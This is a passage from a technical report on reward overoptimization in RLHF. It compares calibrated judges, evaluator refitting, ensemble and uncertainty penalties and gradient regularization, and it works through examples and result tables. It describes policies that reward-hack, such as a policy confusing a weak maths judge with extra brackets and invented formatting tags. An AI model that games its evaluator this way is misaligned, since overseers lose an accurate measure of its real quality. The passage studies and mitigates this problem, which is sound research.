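The gold evaluator is a verdict-only model from the same family as the judges, so it may be biased towards policies trained by verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the verdict-only side in just 42 of 80 cases. In one run with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories had the same opening line when the gold rating peaked. A high gold rating is therefore weak evidence of good writing, even though the two evaluators' ratings clearly diverged.

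### A reward that stayed close to the truth

The error doesn't always grow. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems, using a judge with about 27 billion parameters. The judge reads a problem and a response, but not the reference answer, and outputs the probability that the response's final answer is correct. To remove any preference for the option listed first, they asked the judge the question with the options in both orders and averaged the results.

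They then calibrated the probability p with two fitted constants:

reward = σ( 1.036 logit(p) − 0.556 )

Here logit(p) is the log-odds of p, and σ converts log-odds back to a probability. For example, an original probability of 80% becomes about 71%. The constants came from 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and stayed fixed while the policy trained.

The 25,600 training responses were checked against an answer key, but the results didn't affect the reward. Throughout training, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. A separate test on 500 problems shows that true accuracy improved. The table also includes a comparison judge that used the same underlying model and calibration method but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions.

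| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH500 | Average reward minus truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | not reported |
| Comparison judge | 75.5% | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Main judge | 76.8% | −0.04 to −0.06 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 0 |

The two judges' accuracy results differ by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error, although one judge's scores were about twice as far from the truth. Training compares responses to the same problem, so undervaluing all of them equally has no effect. The judges also had little influence on the 57% of problems where the policy's eight attempts were all correct or all incorrect.

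A steady average could hide large errors that cancel. To check for this, the researchers grouped responses by score and compared each group's average score with its accuracy. The typical difference was 0.074 for the main judge and 0.141 for the comparison judge. Responses lengthened as much with the answer key as with the main judge, so the added length wasn't a sign of exploitation.

The same judge was less reliable on hard problems. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the policy had mostly failed, the judge assigned answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, while true accuracy was 0.17. The policy still improved to 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key. The judge accepted a steady 9–10% of wrong answers throughout, which suggests that it overrated answers because of the choice of problems and not because of anything the policy learned.

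Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each experiment once, for at most 100 updates, and only in maths. Their judge was about 15 times the size of the policy. Any of these conditions could have kept the error from growing, and a longer run might produce the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

### Refitting the evaluator

In iterative training, developers collect new labels for the policy's latest responses, refit the reward model and resume training the policy. This resembles training an autoencoder's encoder more between decoder updates, because refitting corrects the reward model on the responses the policy currently produces.

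The earlier example of a prompt with three answers shows what this can and can't fix. B is the best answer, with a quality of 7 but a score of only 5.

| Stage | Policy's answer | True quality | Score | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train on the original scores | C | 4 | 8 | +4 |
| Refit the evaluator on C | C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Train the policy again | A | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Refitting removes the error and lets quality recover from 4 to 6. But the policy never gives answer B, so the evaluator never learns that B is the best answer. The gap has closed without the policy reaching the target. To find B, developers would have to label some answers the policy doesn't currently favour.

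Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and a public dataset, and their results show the benefit of a single refit. Training only on the policy's responses raised accuracy on those responses from 58.7% to 66.0%, but lowered accuracy on the public dataset by 13 points. An even mixture achieved most of the gain with almost no loss of accuracy on the public dataset. The labeled responses came from the starting policy, so the experiment doesn't show what several rounds of refitting would do.

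Recalibration is a less demanding kind of refit. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was overconfident about computer programs, and recalibrating it on 100 labelled examples reduced its calibration error on programs from 0.142 to 0.090. The responses stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from changing the judge.

Some methods train the policy and the evaluator together. Agnihotri and Kapoor cite *RL Tango* (2025), which trains an answer generator and a verifier jointly, among recent attempts to prevent exploitation. A smaller evaluator error is not enough to show that such a method works. In the three-answer example, the starting policy has an average error of 0.7 and an average quality of 5.7. After one round of training and refitting, the error falls to zero, but quality also falls, to 4. Scoring the new answers with the *original* evaluator gives an error of 4, so training increased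 the error before refitting removed it.

### When the error grows, stays flat or falls

With a fixed evaluator, the error grows when the policy can reach responses that score better without being better, and training lasts long enough for it to do so. True quality may rise for a while first, as Gao and colleagues found. The error can stay flat when the evaluator recognises good responses among those the policy produces, because improving the responses then reliably raises the score. The calibrated maths judge is the clearest example of this.

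The most dependable way to reduce the evaluator's error is to correct it with labels from outside the training loop. A fixed evaluator's error could also fall by chance, if the highest-scoring responses happen to be ones it scores accurately. But maximising the score does not favour accurately scored responses, and in Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiments the policy moved towards wrong answers that people approved with more confidence. To steer the policy away from unreliable scores, developers have to change the objective, for instance by using ensembles of reward models or gradient regularisation.

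## Penalising the evaluator's uncertainty or error

To steer a policy towards responses that the evaluator scores accurately, developers can subtract a penalty from the score wherever the evaluator seems unreliable. The policy can then raise its reward by moving to responses with a smaller penalty, much as a smaller gap raises the ELBO. Whether quality also improves depends on how closely the penalty matches the evaluator's actual error.

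### Cautious ways to combine reward models

The usual sign of unreliability is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same task. The simplest rule for combining their scores is to take the mean. More cautious rules take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from the mean.

Suppose five reward models give response A scores of 0.1, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.9, and response B scores of 0.55, 0.65, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.85. A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. B has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

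| Rule | A | B | Preferred response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.7 | A |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.82 | 0.695 | A |
| Lowest score | 0.1 | 0.55 | B |

Subtracting one standard deviation gives B the higher score, 0.6 to 0.4. The variance penalty would need a weight above 0.86 to rank B higher.

Choosing B is right if the mean overestimates A by enough. If the true quality is 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A, the penalty gains 0.4, but if A's true quality is 1.0, the penalty loses 0.3. When the means are right on average and the policy has only these two options, choosing B lowers true quality on average.

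The case for caution is stronger when the policy can search many uncertain responses. Suppose ten responses are worth 0.5 each, and their mean scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.6. The highest score will average about 1.42. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.82, which still beats B's 0.6, so the policy tends to choose a response worse than B. On these averages, B wins only if the penalty exceeds about 1.45 standard deviations.

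### Early results with ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested these rules in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, where a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the main reward models had 44 million. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. Some experiments made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people.

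With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually declined under the ensemble's plain mean, but not under its lowest score or the variance penalty.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone only reduced the decline, but adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which substantially lowered the gold score.

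Coste and colleagues also measured how much the ensemble disagreed about the policy's outputs. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the ensemble's plain mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The penalty kept the policy away from responses that strongly divided the ensemble, but did not reduce disagreement below its starting level.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task as a reward model. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries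 and dialogue.

Each member's scores have an arbitrary zero point, which can differ between prompts, so taking the lowest score could be meaningless. The researchers therefore added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

The table shows how often the best of many summaries beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model. Both ensembles used the plain mean.

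| Evaluator | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble whose members share their pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble whose members have separate pretraining | 90.0% |

The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of members. The plain mean usually performed best or close to it, so most of the benefit came from averaging out individual mistakes rather than from penalising disagreement.

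### Errors that every member shares

Even when the members of an ensemble were pretrained separately, they shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found several habits that policies developed because every member rewarded them. When they trained a policy to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

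An ensemble can estimate uncertainty well for responses close to its training data, but far from that data all its members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction and so agree on a wrong score. Suppose all five reward models give a response C a score of 0.9, although its true quality is only 0.2. Every cautious rule in the earlier table would rank C above both A and B. The plain mean would rank A first, so if A's true quality is above 0.2, penalising disagreement makes the result worse.

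Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can detect a shared error. Raising a response's true quality by some amount and lowering every judge's error on it by the same amount would leave the scores unchanged. The five scores of 0.9 could come from a true quality of 0.9 and no error, or from a true quality of 0.2 and a shared error of 0.7.

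They also show how correlation between errors affects disagreement. For J judges whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ,

variance of the mean score's error = σ² [ 1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J ]

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The second formula assumes that the judges have no separate biases for particular prompts. With five judges and σ² = 1, the formulas give these values.

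| Correlation between errors | Variance of the mean score's error | Expected disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Disagreement falls tenfold from the top row to the bottom, while the error variance of the mean score more than quadruples. A disagreement penalty would favour the kind of response in the bottom row.

Afrin and Shihab tested six rules for choosing among 32 responses to each of a set of maths problems with known answers. With five judges, using the plain mean selected a correct answer on 10.0% of 120 problems. Using the lowest score or the uncertainty penalty raised this to 10.8%, a difference of one problem. The language model that wrote the responses solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the test could not detect small differences. Averaging five judges reduced the overestimate compared with using one, and slightly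 improved the choice of answers.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Ensembles are expensive because every member has to score every response. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, propose a single reward model, PURM, that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. They fit both to ordinary comparisons by averaging the predicted preference over the two responses' distributions. To estimate uncertainty, they measure how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of earlier responses. For two responses, the overlap is

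√[ 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²) ] × exp[ −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)) ]

The policy's reward is μ minus 10 times the average overlap. In the main test, GPT-4o-mini compared a three-billion-parameter policy's responses with GPT-4o's. The policy won 14.6% of comparisons before training.

| Reward | Updates before the peak | Highest win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
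| Ensemble, variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 896 | 50.3% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

Ensembles delayed the decline but hardly raised the peak, while PURM did both. Without the penalty, PURM performed about as well as an ordinary reward model, and with a penalty weight of 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

The overlap formula treats a response with an unusually high score as certain unless the model also gives it a large σ, even though such a score may well be a mistake. If all earlier responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a new response with the same distribution overlaps with them completely, so its penalty is 10. If its mean is 4 instead, the overlap is 0.14 and the penalty is only 1.4. In tests by Sun and colleagues, PURM's uncertainty was higher for unfamiliar subjects and inconsistent labels, but they didn't check whether it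 matched PURM's error on the policy's own responses.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure distance from the training data instead. Let e be the list of numbers with which the reward model represents a prompt and response just before it calculates the score. The uncertainty is

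U = b √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e )

Here b is a constant, and the matrix M is the sum of e eᵀ over the training responses, plus a small constant on the diagonal. Suppose e has two components, and the training data contain 100 examples that point along the first and one that points along the second. If the diagonal constant is 1, a new response along the first direction has an uncertainty of 0.10b, and one along the second has 0.71b. This measure can identify an unfamiliar response even when the members of an ensemble would give it similar scores, provided the reward model represents it differently from familiar ones.

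### Uncertainty, error and quality measured together

To test whether a penalty works as intended, researchers need to track the evaluator's uncertainty, its error and the true quality of the policy's outputs during the same training. Few have done so. Eisenstein and colleagues measured disagreement and quality, but mostly in separate experiments. Coste and colleagues reported gold scores, proxy scores and disagreement for similar training, but did not test how closely disagreement followed the evaluator's error.

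Zhang and colleagues compared uncertainty with error most directly, recording the proxy score, the gold score and the uncertainty every ten updates during ordinary training on dialogue and summarisation. Their uncertainty measure rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores grew. Disagreement among three smaller reward models tracked the error poorly on summaries, and using five models didn't fix this.

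They then used this uncertainty to train policies with a method called AdvPO. The penalties described above use the worst plausible score of each response separately, but AdvPO uses the single plausible reward function that is worst for the policy's responses on average, compared with a set of reference answers. One reward function usually can't be the worst case for every response at once, so AdvPO is less pessimistic. During AdvPO training, uncertainty stayed roughly level and the gold score remained high, whereas ordinary training increased uncertainty and eventually lowered the gold score.

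In a separate test with reward models trained on human preferences, a combination of GPT-4 and human assessors preferred AdvPO's summaries in 67% of cases and those produced with a per-response penalty in 30%. Both methods used the same uncertainty measure. But AdvPO also beat a version of itself without reference answers by 74% to 17%, so those answers may account for much of its lead.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, saw a similar pattern on summaries. Their ensemble members shared one large model and differed only in small added components, which were trained to differ from each other. When they trained a policy on the ensemble's mean, the policy's gold score rose and then fell. When they also penalised the standard deviation, uncertainty stayed within a limited range and the gold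 score no longer declined. The final proxy score was lower than without the penalty, but the gold score was higher.

These results suggest that an uncertainty penalty improves quality mainly by stopping the policy from moving to unreliable responses. There is little sign that uncertainty falls below its starting level. In each case, however, "true" quality was measured by another reward model, which may share errors with the ensemble. Zhai and colleagues also warn that a penalty can discourage good responses that are only slightly unusual.

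### Penalising steep rewards

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the error itself. A reward model R predicts that people will prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where σ now denotes the function that converts log-odds to a probability. Its loss on a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual preference. The ideal objective is

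average score − γ × average loss on pairs of the policy's responses

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating this loss would require people to compare new responses throughout training, so the researchers replace it with something they can compute:

average score − γ × ‖ gradient of the average score ‖²

The gradient describes how fast the average score changes as the policy's parameters change. The penalty therefore favours flat maxima, where small changes to the policy hardly affect the score.

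The argument that flatness makes the reward model more accurate has three steps. First, the penalty steers training towards policies in a flat region. Second, two similar responses from a policy in such a region are unlikely to have very different scores. Third, if true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, a sharp difference in their scores must be an error.

The last step has an exact form. Suppose the true qualities of two similar responses differ by at most d, but their scores differ by more than K, which is larger than d. If a fraction P of the policy's pairs are like this, the reward model's loss exceeds that of a perfect reward model by at least

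2 [ σ(K) − σ(d) ]² P

With K = 2, d = 0.5 and P = 0.1, this minimum is 0.013. Flattening the reward lowers it but puts no upper limit on the loss, because a reward model can be wrong without being steep. The earlier steps also assume that responses vary continuously and follow a normal distribution. Language models choose from discrete tokens, so the argument gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee it will work.

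The method takes fairly little compute. The program calculates the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it and calculates the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients gives the gradient of the penalty. In one set-up, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

### Reward accuracy and win rates

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the idea indirectly, with reference resets. The KL penalty then measures distance from a recent version of the policy, updated every few hundred steps, instead of from the starting policy. On a summarisation task with a gold reward model, the gradient rose after each reset and then fell, and the reward model's loss on the policy's current summaries fell with it. A one-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries in 78.1% of cases with resets and 62.2% with an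 ordinary KL penalty. Both the gradient and the loss followed the cycle of resets, so the smaller gradient may not have caused the reward model's greater accuracy.

A better test varied the strength of the gradient penalty. Stronger penalties gave a lower loss, and the strongest brought it below its starting level, which neither KL penalties nor resets did. The policy had apparently moved to summaries that the fixed reward model could rank more reliably. This is the clearest case among the experiments in this section of a policy reducing its evaluator's error.

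Quality rose and then fell as the penalty increased. In single runs with a different policy on the same task, the win rate was 48.7% at a penalty strength of 0.0003, 58.4% at 0.001, 55.5% at 0.003 and 47.6% at 0.01. If the loss also fell steadily in this policy, the strongest penalties improved accuracy but made the summaries worse.

For a broader comparison, the researchers trained policies to follow general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano both provided the preference data and judged the results, so its judgments served as the measure of true quality. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat the reference responses.

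| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

In a repeat of the whole process for the middle size, the gradient penalty did best with the less accurate reward models. With the most accurate one, resets scored 42.4% and the gradient penalty 40.2%. This fits the theory, since a more accurate reward model has fewer errors to avoid.

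### Experiments with a weak judge

The largest effect came from school-level maths problems scored by a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. This judge received the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. Ackermann and colleagues also trained policies with an exact check of the final answer. Both set-ups gave up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for correct formatting. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

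| Training | Judge, 0.5-billion policy | Judge, 1.5-billion policy | Exact check, 0.5-billion policy | Exact check, 1.5-billion policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the smaller policy learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient grew as the judge's score began to rise sharply and true accuracy began to fall. The larger policy ended up far less accurate than before training.

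The gradient penalty prevented this, but avoiding the judge's errors may not explain the whole gain. When the check was exact, the penalty still raised accuracy by about three to four points over unpenalised training, partly by stopping the policy from concentrating on the formatting rewards. The researchers had not tuned the strength of the KL penalty for these experiments, so the comparison may understate how well it can work. Even so, the gradient penalty's gains over unpenalised training were much larger with the judge, at 20 and 66 points, than with the exact check.

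Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could lead a policy to a region where the reward is flat but wrong. The penalty could then encourage reward hacking, and a small gradient would wrongly suggest that the reward is accurate. They didn't see this in their experiments, but the shared bias toward lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found suggests how it could happen. If a reward model overrates all list-like answers by the same amount, moving from one to another produces no sharp change in score. An ensemble whose members share the bias wouldn't disagree about these answers either.

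### A policy that always gives the same answer

The reward model's error can also disappear because the policy gives it nothing to compare. Ackermann and colleagues don't discuss this case, which this report derives from their formulas.

For a pair of responses, let p be the true probability that people prefer the first and q the reward model's prediction. The reward model's loss exceeds that of a perfect one by the average KL divergence between the preferences given by p and q. If the policy always gives the same answer y to a prompt, both responses in every pair are y. Their true qualities are equal, so p = ½, and the reward model gives them equal scores, so q = ½. The divergence is therefore zero, however good or bad y is and however wrongly the reward model scores it.

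The gradient penalty also vanishes. The gradient depends on how each response's score differs from the policy's average, and when the policy gives only one response, there is no difference.

The loss in the ideal objective stays above zero even with a perfect reward model, because it isn't measured relative to that model's loss. For identical responses it equals log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers whose true qualities differ by 3, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of the choice. The reward model's scores for the answers also differ by 3, but it may rank them in the wrong order.

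| Policy | Loss | Excess loss | Squared gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives both answers equally often, ranked correctly | 0.44 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Gives both answers equally often, ranked wrongly | 1.80 | 1.36 | 0.56 |
| Always gives the better answer | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives the worse answer | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

The ideal objective would penalise a wrong ranking heavily, and would penalise giving a single answer more than giving two correctly ranked ones. The gradient penalty here is the same for the correct ranking and the wrong one, and is smallest when the policy gives only one answer.

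The reward term discourages the policy from giving every prompt the same stock reply, which would usually score badly, and pushes it to find a high-scoring answer to each. But the term doesn't preserve variety for its own sake, and if the reward model ranks the two answers wrongly, the term favours the worse one.

A KL penalty resists the collapse more directly. If the policy always gives the same answer, and the starting policy gave that answer with probability π₀, the penalty is −log π₀ times its weight. For a 100-token answer in which the starting policy gave each token a probability of 0.5, the divergence is about 69 nats. With a weight of 0.05, the policy would lose about 3.5 points of reward. Ackermann and colleagues' main experiments used the gradient penalty instead of a KL penalty, so they lacked this protection.

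Their loss measurements nevertheless suggest that the summarisation policy didn't collapse completely. A useful reward model should start with a loss below 0.69 on the kind of responses it was trained to compare. A complete collapse would have raised the loss to 0.69, but strong gradient penalties lowered it below its starting value. The loss is less useful for ruling out a partial loss of variety, which could be checked simply by counting the distinct responses to each prompt.
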